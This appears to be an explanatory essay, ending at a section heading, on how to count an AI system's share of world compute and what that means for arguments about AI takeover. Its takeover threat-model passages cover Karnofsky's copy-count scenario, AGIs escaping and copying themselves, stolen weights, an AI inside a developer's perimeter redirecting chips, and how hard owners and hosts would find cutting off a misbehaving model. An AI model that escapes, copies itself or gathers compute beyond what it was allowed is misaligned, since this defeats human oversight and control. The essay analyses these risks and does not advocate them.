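# Counting an AI system's share of compute by developer, by model or by coordinated group

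## What a compute share is and why it enters arguments about AI takeover

An AI system's compute share is the fraction of the world's operational AI computing capacity that runs that system at a given date. The concept is used in debates about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems with aims of their own overpower humanity and take control. Some people hold that the supply of chips limits this danger. They argue that AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and sought by many companies and governments, so no single AI system could run on more than a small part of the world's stock. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a single system, which participants in the debate seldom settle first. It could be everything that one developer runs, every copy of one model wherever it runs, or only those copies that act together.

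### Chips, models and copies

In this debate, compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, mostly capacity already in service. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that define it. For a leading model, this can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, a 2026 interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it uses compute with every request. Anyone who has the weights can copy them to another suitable machine, so a company can run the same chatbot in several places at once. A data centre in Ireland might shorten a letter for a clerk in Manchester while another in Iowa finds a bug for a programmer in Texas, each using its own copy of the weights. Heim's rule of thumb is that ten times as many users, each using AI ten times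 as heavily, need close to a hundred times the compute.

The clerk's and the programmer's sessions are separate instances, or running copies, of the model, each with its own context and task. One group of chips commonly serves many instances at once, so an instance is not the same thing as a machine. Nothing in the clerk's conversation reaches the programmer's unless someone has built a channel between them.

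The company that trained the chatbot is its developer. The operator is whoever runs it, on chips that the operator owns or rents. If the developer rents chips from a cloud company in Ireland and decides what they do, it is also the operator there. If a cloud company in Iowa serves the chatbot to its own customers under an agreement with the developer, the cloud company is the operator. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. If the developer had published the weights, the chatbot would be an open-weight model. Anyone with enough chips could then run it, and the developer might never learn how many people did.

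Chips differ in power, so counting them requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses any chip's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses chips' published specifications, and real performance can differ. Inference in particular is often limited by how fast a chip reads its memory, so two fleets with the same H100e rating may serve different numbers of instances. The denominator of a compute share should include only working chips, since chips take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most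 AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute, measured in H100e, at the end of 2025.

### From chips to a population

A percentage of hardware does not by itself say much about power. To get from one to the other, people who write about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can) convert chips into a number of workers:

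compute available ÷ compute that one AI needs = number of AIs

In a hypothetical example, a project controls 100,000 H100e and needs two to run an AI that does the work of one office worker, so it can run 50,000 copies at once. If a more efficient version needs only one H100e, the number of copies doubles on the same chips. Some estimators also multiply by three because chips work 24 hours a day and office workers work eight.

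Both inputs are hard to estimate. The numerator is often inferred from the compute used in training. If a training run takes 2 × 10²⁹ operations and lasts 100 days, its owner must have chips that perform about 2.3 × 10²² operations per second, and those chips can run copies of the model once training ends. Estimates of the denominator commonly start from one of two quantities. One is the computing power needed to match the human brain, for which 10¹⁵ operations per second is a popular guess. The other is the number of tokens (word fragments) a model must process to do what a person does in a day.

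The estimated number of digital workers depends heavily on the choice of anchor. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses usage statistics and the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI had for inference in autumn 2025 to estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000 tokens, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The brain anchor gives about 100,000. All of these figures cover only tasks the models could already do.

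In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimated how many workers the whole world's compute could match. Milkweed took the world's stock at the end of 2024 to be about 4 million H100e and assumed that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour. This gave 8 million workers, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million for a single company doesn't contradict this, because the two estimates are for different years and assume different amounts of compute per hour of work. Milkweed also counted hours round the clock, while Epoch AI counted eight-hour days. Readers who see either figure without its unit, whether a company or the world, can't tell how large a thing it describes.

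The denominator is also hard to define, because it depends on what counts as one AI. A reader of one such estimate suggested that the first transformative AI might be a swarm of perhaps millions of copies, none of which would be transformative on its own. Taylor, a co-author of the estimate, agreed that training a model that is already an AGI and then running it was far from the only possibility. If the whole swarm counts as one AI, the project in the invented example has one AI instead of 50,000, running on the same chips.

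### Karnofsky's copy count

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky made the best-known use of this arithmetic in the takeover debate. He wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity by outnumbering people, even if it was no cleverer than they are. He supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the training compute by the compute needed to run one copy gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever had the compute to train the system could therefore use the same amount to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

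The result is a total amount of work, which still has to be converted into a share of compute. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once, and they would complete that total in 100 days. Their share of the world's compute would depend on how many chips everyone else has in 2036, which Karnofsky's calculation doesn't include.

Karnofsky's numbers are best read as a historical estimate. They come from biological anchors, a 2020 forecasting framework that used the human brain as a guide to how much compute AI would need. In that framework, training takes an enormous amount of compute and running takes little. Karnofsky set the compute needed for running at a tenth of the framework's central figure, which is well within its margin of error.

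One critique, written soon afterwards, objected mainly that the argument ignores the state of the world in which those copies would appear. The critic expected the United States and China to fight over chips, raw materials and AI designs in the years before 2036, each regarding the other's lead as a near-existential threat. Governments would probably pay for the first human-level AI and direct it, quite possibly towards drones, mines and surveillance instead of commercial research. At 2021 prices, the training run alone would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic also doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within the six months to two years before rivals caught up. A manager who suddenly receives a million staff has to invent jobs and a hierarchy for them, and new products have to go through physical trials and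 regulators however many researchers there are. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible, but thought it did not require so many copies.

Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer. This uses more compute on every task, which challenges the assumption that AI will be cheap to run. OpenAI's o3 model, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 for a single task on one benchmark. *Scaling inference*, an essay from the early days of these reasoning models, argued that if the first AGIs were that expensive, the threat from sheer numbers in Karnofsky's scenario would be "much less plausible". *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) pointed out that if a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. There might even be a period in which human-level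 AI costs more than human labour.

It is unclear how long such a period would last. *Scaling inference* also estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, and a commenter replied that much of the point of an expensive reasoning model is to produce training data for a successor that does the same work cheaply. Later forecasts still predict large numbers of copies. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company at the end of 2027 can run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Karnofsky's argument still holds in that the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it, but the figure of several hundred million no longer stands as a forecast. The ratio between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it has to be estimated again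 for each generation of models.

### The scarcity argument

Karnofsky's critics on the matter of cost were, in effect, saying that compute is too scarce for the numbers he had in mind. People have generalised that thought into a reason for calm. One version in online discussion is that an escaped AI would not mean doom so long as most hardware stays under human control and the escaped model is not much more efficient than the tame ones. Stated with its premises in the open, the scarcity argument is roughly this:

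1. To overpower humanity, an AI system would need a large share of the world's compute.
2. Compute is scarce and contested.
3. No one AI system holds such a share or could soon gain it.
4. Therefore a takeover by an AI system is unlikely, or would at least be slow.

Premise 1 is open to doubt, since a small share might be enough for a sufficiently capable system, but this section assumes it for now. Premise 2 has good support. Scientific American reported that in March 2026 heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Heim traces the causes far down the supply chain. Chipmakers will not expand their factories without committed customers, demand for gas turbines had been flat for a decade, and memory was in short supply. He said that if there were a hundred times more users tomorrow, there would not be enough compute to serve them. Premise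 2 is also meant to support premise 3, because nobody acquires a large share quickly or unnoticed when every chip has several bidders.

The problem is in premise 3, which can't be checked against a table of chip ownership until "one AI system" is defined. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer of the chatbot in the earlier example uses 10% of the world's compute, with 4 percentage points going to serving the chatbot and 6 to research and other models. Cloud companies use another 2% to serve the same chatbot to their own customers. A few thousand of its instances, using 0.01%, are working together on one engineering project. Suppose also that a takeover would need 8%. If the system is everything the developer runs, it has 10% and premise 3 is false. If the system is the chatbot, it has 6% and the premise is true, at least for now. If the system is the group of instances working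 together, the premise is true by a very wide margin, unless the group can enlist other instances, in which case its current share is a poor guide to its future share.

The chips are the same in all of these answers. Premise 3 is neither true nor false until someone specifies the unit, so better data on data centres alone would not settle it. The conclusion also follows only if the unit stays the same from premise 1 to premise 3.

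Not everyone agrees that copies of one model are one system. In the discussion under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a commenter accepted that a billion copies of GPT-5 running at once could change the world in major ways, but did not think they would form a single coherent superintelligence. One reason was that a million copies, each trained further on its own task, probably could not be merged into one model of the same size that did every task as well as the separate copies did.

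### One project's chips or the world's

The same ambiguity leads people who agree about the arithmetic to dispute the population formula. The estimate that Taylor co-wrote divides one project's compute, inferred from the size of its training run, by the compute one AGI needs. To allow for several projects, it multiplies the result by two if only the United States and China build AGI, or by three if three leading companies do. It counts only a project's own chips, on the grounds that rivals would be competing for the rest and that a government with an AGI would probably not let it run on machines outside the project.

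A critic answered that for most purposes the upper term should be the compute of the whole world, including consumer PCs. The critic listed four ways AGIs could spread beyond the original project: the AGI might escape and copy itself, someone might leak or steal the weights, other developers might invent the same thing, or the first developer might buy the compute. In the last case, a company whose AI can replace skilled people in any remote job earns more from a rented chip than any other customer can, so it outbids them and spends the proceeds on more chips. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the cloud provider's machines end up running AGIs whichever company wins.

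The replies were mostly about speed. Another commenter pointed out that the developer can't grow rich until customers decide to spend their money, and that cloud providers have contracts to honour. The estimators also expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the supply, and expected few enough companies near the frontier to keep the multiplier modest. The critic accepted that there could be an interval before any of the four things happened, but thought the count for that interval matters only if something in it changes what comes after. The critic seems to have the stronger case about the direction of change, since competition for chips doesn't hold AGIs back when all the serious bidders are running them. But the auction argument proves little by itself about the pace, which also depends on how long the contracts last and how fast the revenue arrives.

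In the invented example above, the project had 100,000 H100e and could run 50,000 AIs. If the world has 10 million H100e, the estimators' method, with two equal projects, gives 100,000 AIs on 2% of the world's compute, while the critic's gives 5 million on all of it. The first count would reassure a defender of premise 3. The second should alarm them only if all those AIs make up one system, and the auction gives no reason to think so, because it fills the provider's machines with the AIs of two companies bidding against each other. The estimators' multiplier has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it combines an American project's AIs and a Chinese project's into a single population, whether or not the two groups would ever act together.

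## Counting everything a developer runs

The data is better for developers than for models or coordinated groups. A developer's share includes all the compute it uses for research, training and inference. But "uses" is hard to define, because one company can own a chip that another rents, and the company that pays for it does not always decide what the chip runs.

### Owning, renting and controlling chips

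Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This estimate credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no compute in it. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

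The legal owner of the chips need not be a technology company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is obtaining more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. AI XPV Platform will own one of the larger fleets in the world but will not decide what the chips compute.

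Use is a better guide. It covers the chips that a developer rents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the chips that a parent company allocates to its own AI lab, as Google and Meta do. Operational control is narrower. It is the power to decide what a set of chips runs, reassign them and switch them off. A practical test is whether the developer could move the chips from one job to another tomorrow without anyone else's consent. Most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent probably pass. Those used to serve a developer's model to a cloud company's own customers may not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the effect of including or excluding these chips at around 10% to 25% of a developer's total.

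Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models, is a hard case because its parent has so many other uses for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half runs Gemini for business customers, but outside companies, Anthropic among them, also rent chips from it. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half to DeepMind. It attributes 57% of the other half, which also runs systems that choose advertisements and recommendations. DeepMind's part of the whole is therefore:

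0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

This comes to about 1.6 million H100e. Both percentages involve much guesswork, and DeepMind's actual share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

The control test gives a higher figure, because Google's management, not DeepMind's, ultimately decides where Google's chips go. It could move chips from the advertising systems to Gemini if it accepted the loss of revenue. The whole internal half and DeepMind's part of the cloud half total about 2.3 million H100e, all of which Google could redirect without taking chips back from outside customers. The 1.6 million figure is the right one for what DeepMind runs now, but Google could give Gemini at least 2.3 million at short notice.

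Colossus 1 raises the opposite problem because its user changed but its owner did not. SpaceX owns this data centre near Memphis, and its AI division SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, used it to develop the Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 280,000 H100e, together with part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Compute equal to nearly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025 thus passed to a rival. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user. Adding the chips SpaceX owns to the chips Anthropic uses would therefore count Colossus 1 twice.

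Under the control test, Colossus 1 counts toward Anthropic's share for as long as Anthropic decides what runs there. But SpaceX keeps the building and the power supply, so it can still switch the chips off. Such arrangements are becoming common enough that ownership is a poor guide to who decides what runs on the chips. Even Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

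### How much each developer uses

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of compute use by five American developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million H100e, the middle of three estimates of the world's running total.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
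| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Meta's interval is wide for the same reason as DeepMind's. Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000. The list leaves out the leading Chinese developers because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover them.

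None of these companies publishes a list of its chips. OpenAI came closest by disclosing the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI first has to decide whether the 1.9 GW is the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole facility, including cooling. It gives the first reading a 90% chance, partly because the second implies surprisingly few chips.

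The next step is to estimate which chips draw that power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware on contracts of several years, so the chips it adds in a year should resemble the mix that Nvidia sold a few months earlier. An H100, including its share of the server and networking, draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's fleet contained both kinds and some older chips, and averaged roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. After small corrections to the disclosed power, that gives 1.74 million H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million.

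The figure for Anthropic has weaker support. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and OpenAI, as a competitor, is not a neutral source. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt, and estimates a total of 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that it had about three quarters as much power. Cheaper chips could explain the difference, as could growth late in the year, which would only partly show up in the full year's spending. The interval for Anthropic allows for some of this, since its upper bound is twice its lower bound.

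### The world total

The denominator is uncertain too, because chips counted as sold may not be running yet. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but they record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reported in May 2025 that installation alone took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months.

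Because sales grow so fast, a short delay removes a large part of the total. With a delay of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI puts at about 16 million H100e. With two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million. OpenAI's share changes accordingly:

| Delay between sale and use | World total (H100e) | OpenAI's share (median) | OpenAI's share (90% interval for its compute) |
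|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 8.7% | 6.3%–10.9% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 10.9% | 7.8%–13.7% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 14.5% | 10.4%–18.2% |

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of a world total of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. The 51% is too high because the lower total assumes a longer delay, which also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. The estimates for their labs should therefore fall along with the world total. With Epoch AI's lowest figures for the running part of those two fleets, the five developers have about 47% of 12 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that together they probably used less than half.

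The 20 million figure is an estimate that changes as Epoch AI revises its data. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) raised its figure for the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, after concluding that Google had switched to newer designs sooner than Epoch AI first thought. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. In April Epoch AI (2026) found that its ownership data had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the total by about 5%. The sales count also leaves out smaller chipmakers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired, although Epoch AI expects retirements to have made little difference so far.

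By late 2026 all of these totals are well out of date. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is an eighth of the total running nine months earlier, if the estimate of 16 million is right. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the running stock grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100e by the end of December. Li also found that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times. A developer with the newest chips may therefore run a larger share of the world's instances than its share of H100e suggests.

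There is no equally careful estimate of developers' use for the end of 2026 yet, but a rough one is possible for Anthropic. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 GW in 2026, up from 1.4 GW. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, 5 GW would provide 4.3 million H100e, or about 10% of 42 million. If all the added capacity were as efficient as a GB200, Anthropic would have about 5.5 million, or 13%. Either way, its share has grown from about 7% at the end of 2025.

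### Two developers with 80%

The scarcity argument needs shares to stay small as well as to be small now. Epoch AI published a simple illustration in May 2026 of how they might not. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. They grow a third faster than the world, so their share after *t* years is:

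share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84%, or about 80%, after five. Everyone else's compute still grows 48-fold over the five years, while the two developers' compute grows about a thousandfold.

Those absolute growth rates almost certainly can't last. If the world's compute tripled every year for five years, 16 million H100e would become 3.9 billion. Running them as GB200s would take about 3,200 GW, which is close to the world's average electricity consumption today. But the share depends only on the ratio between the two growth rates. A slowdown that affected everyone equally would still leave the two developers with 84%, so the gap between their growth rate and everyone else's would have to close to prevent that.

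The gap must close eventually, because no share can pass 100%. Once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their fleets can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips and data centres. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

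Long contracts could close it sooner, because other customers hold much of the existing compute and buying them out is expensive. Money could also run short. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But investors have lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concluded from this case that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term, at least while established suppliers such as Google and Broadcom guarantee part of the debt.

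So far the gap seems to have persisted. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling annually and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year. The comparison is loose because the price of compute changes. Chips are getting cheaper for a given amount of computing power, but rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reported that the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to be on a path to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. That is faster than in Epoch AI's illustration, where they pass half after a little more than three years.

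But the 80% is shared by two rivals. If they split it evenly, each has 40%, still about four times OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. A defender of the scarcity argument who counts compute by developer would have to explain why the gap will close well before then.

### For and against the developer as the unit

The best reason to count by developer is that one management can put all of a developer's chips to one purpose. A count of the chips that serve a model today leaves out those that could be switched to running it. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If it stopped its research and training and ran its best model on all its chips, it could serve about twice as many instances. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that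 less than a third of this went to serving customers. Moving the rest to inference would more than triple the compute available for running models.

The developer's security perimeter matters for a similar reason. The same staff accounts, networks and scheduling software typically control both research and inference chips, so an intruder who took over the scheduler could redirect both. An AI system that the developer already uses to manage experiments would already be inside the perimeter. This is less true of a developer that rents from many companies. The chips Anthropic uses are in buildings that belong to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others, each of which has its own guards and engineers and can shut a tenant out.

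However, a developer is not a single AI system. It trains and runs many models at once, including failed experiments, small test models and, at some companies, image and video generators. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models. DeepMind and Meta's lab also do basic research that has little to do with their chatbots. Epoch AI counts chips available to a developer even when they are idle. No single model at OpenAI was running on 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. For the scarcity argument, the developer's share is best treated as an upper limit on what one of its models could quickly come to use.

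The owner of the chips can also cut the developer off. Broadcom can take over the lease on Anthropic's TPUs or have the racks sold if Anthropic stops paying. A cloud company could presumably act much faster in an emergency by switching off the power. How much safety this adds depends on how many owners would have to act. To stop everything OpenAI ran at the end of 2025, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would all have had to notice the danger and agree that stopping it was worth losing one of their largest customers. Google owns nearly all the chips that DeepMind uses, so the owner and the developer have the same management, and a cut-off offers little independent protection.

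### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds for training compute, and neither measures a share of running compute. The EU AI Act applies its threshold to each model, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, passed in 2025, also starts from the model, but its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

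These thresholds count the operations used to train a model, however long training takes, whereas a compute share measures capacity at one moment. At its chips' peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight hours. A company with a fleet a hundredth of that size would need nearly five weeks, and in practice both would take longer. Either company could train a model that crosses California's threshold, although OpenAI would have about 11% of the world's compute and the smaller company about 0.1%.

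## Counting one closed model across many clouds

A model's compute share is all the compute that runs one set of weights, whoever operates the chips, divided by the world's operational AI compute. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private or shares them with a few cloud companies under contract, so the model has few operators. Unlike the developer's share, the model's share excludes the developer's research, training runs and other models, but includes third-party hosting, in which cloud companies serve the model to their own customers. That is why the chatbot in the earlier invented example had 6% of the world's compute while its developer had 10%.

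The same sum can be done roughly for OpenAI. About half of its 1.74 million H100e served customers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have used up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, or another 0.44 million H100e. Adding that to the half that served customers gives 1.31 million, or 8.2% of a world total of 16 million. OpenAI's share as a developer is 10.9%. If the hosting was half the size of OpenAI's fleet, an upper bound that Epoch AI gave in May 2026, the total would be 1.74 million. The two shares would then be equal, but only half of the chips in each count would be in both.

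Some research chips belong in the model's share too, because a developer's engineers use the finished model for their own work. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because much of its compute goes to running the model as it attempts tasks, but the developer adjusts the weights after each batch of attempts. It is simplest to count this compute as training.

### How a cloud company hosts a closed model

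OpenAI uses other companies' clouds both to run its own services and to distribute its products, and only the second is third-party hosting. In 2025 it agreed to run its own services on Google's cloud, which leaves OpenAI as the operator. A February 2026 deal put Amazon between OpenAI and the customer by making Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

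Anthropic's Claude models have been on several clouds for longer. AWS sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026), and Google and Microsoft sell it through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies all host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it counts chips by owner and has no separate figure for hosting.

The sale of a model through a cloud company is weak evidence about who operates the chips. Amazon said in 2025 that developers on its Bedrock service deliver their models to Amazon, which copies them into accounts that only Amazon can enter. The weights sit in Amazon's data centres, Amazon runs the chips, and the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the model's answers. Microsoft described a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, where they ran separately from ChatGPT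 and OpenAI's own API, and Microsoft monitored for abuse. But when Claude arrived on Microsoft's Foundry service in late 2025, Microsoft handled access and billing while the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure.

This division matters for safety because nobody sees everything the model does. If some instances of Claude began to misbehave in the same way, Anthropic might notice it among its own customers, but Amazon would hold the records of the other instances.

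Control over the model is also divided. Only the developer can produce a new version, but the cloud company has to install it and decides how many chips the model gets. Customers can often stay on an older version until the cloud company retires it. Reuters obtained the confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms. This might influence how they allocate compute and how hard they promote Claude.

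Withdrawing a model is probably the hardest step for a developer to take alone. OpenAI could presumably remove a dangerous model from ChatGPT within hours, but it would need Microsoft's cooperation to remove the copies on Azure. Under terms the two companies agreed in April 2026, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*.

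Anthropic has a different difficulty because a dispute with a host would be expensive. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic has promised to spend whether or not it uses the capacity: $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036, about $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. Anthropic can end any of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not remedy the breach. The agreements oblige Anthropic to buy capacity and are separate from the right to sell Claude. Even so, if a host kept an unsafe version running, Anthropic could not punish it by taking its business elsewhere unless it was willing to pay for capacity twice.

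### Estimating hosted compute from revenue

No cloud company publishes the number of chips on which it hosts Claude or OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI estimates it from financial figures. Its September 2026 methodology starts with the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025 as their cut of sales. The partners reportedly receive about half of the gross margin, which is what remains of a sale after the cost of serving it. If that margin is between 40% and 80%, the partners' cut is between 20% and 40% of sales, so sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Claude.

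The last step converts revenue into compute:

hosted share of compute = hosted share of inference revenue × inference's share of compute

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If inference accounted for 45% of the spending and hosted sales for 22% of inference revenue, hosted Claude used about 10% of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI estimates.

The filing that Reuters obtained gives a much larger figure for sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. 龙 reports that these sales were $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million, which is close to the payment that Epoch AI used but only 16% of the sales. Using 47% in the formula instead of 22% raises hosted Claude's share of Anthropic's compute to about 21%.

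Both sales figures could be right if some customers pay through a cloud company but Anthropic runs the model itself. Suppose the clouds keep 30% of a sale when they host the model and 3% when they only handle billing. Fees of $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion would then mean about $1.06 billion of hosted sales, almost exactly what Epoch AI assumed. The true split is not public, so 10% to 20% is a reasonable range. That is 120,000 to 240,000 H100e, or around 1% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025.

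The formula also assumes that each dollar of revenue takes the same compute to earn. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic earns money from both metered use and subscriptions. A subscriber who uses Claude all day for a flat fee can consume far more compute per dollar than a company that pays for every request. If many subscribers do this, the hosted share of compute is smaller than the hosted share of revenue.

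In May 2026, Epoch AI thought third-party hosting might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as the upper bound, and roughly 25% to Anthropic's. Hosting for the two developers together might have taken up to about 5% of the world's compute. By September, Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI was 25%, and the figure for Anthropic had fallen to 10%.

The two figures for Anthropic are also measured against different totals. In May, Epoch AI added hosted Claude to Anthropic's total, but in September it treated hosted Claude as already part of that total. An extra 25% is 20% of the combined amount, so the sales in the filing, taken at face value, support the May estimate better than the September one.

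The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. Until 2026, OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models, so every $1 billion it received meant $5 billion in sales for Microsoft. The number of chips behind those sales depends on Microsoft's prices and how efficiently it ran the models.

### Money, control and weights as separate tests

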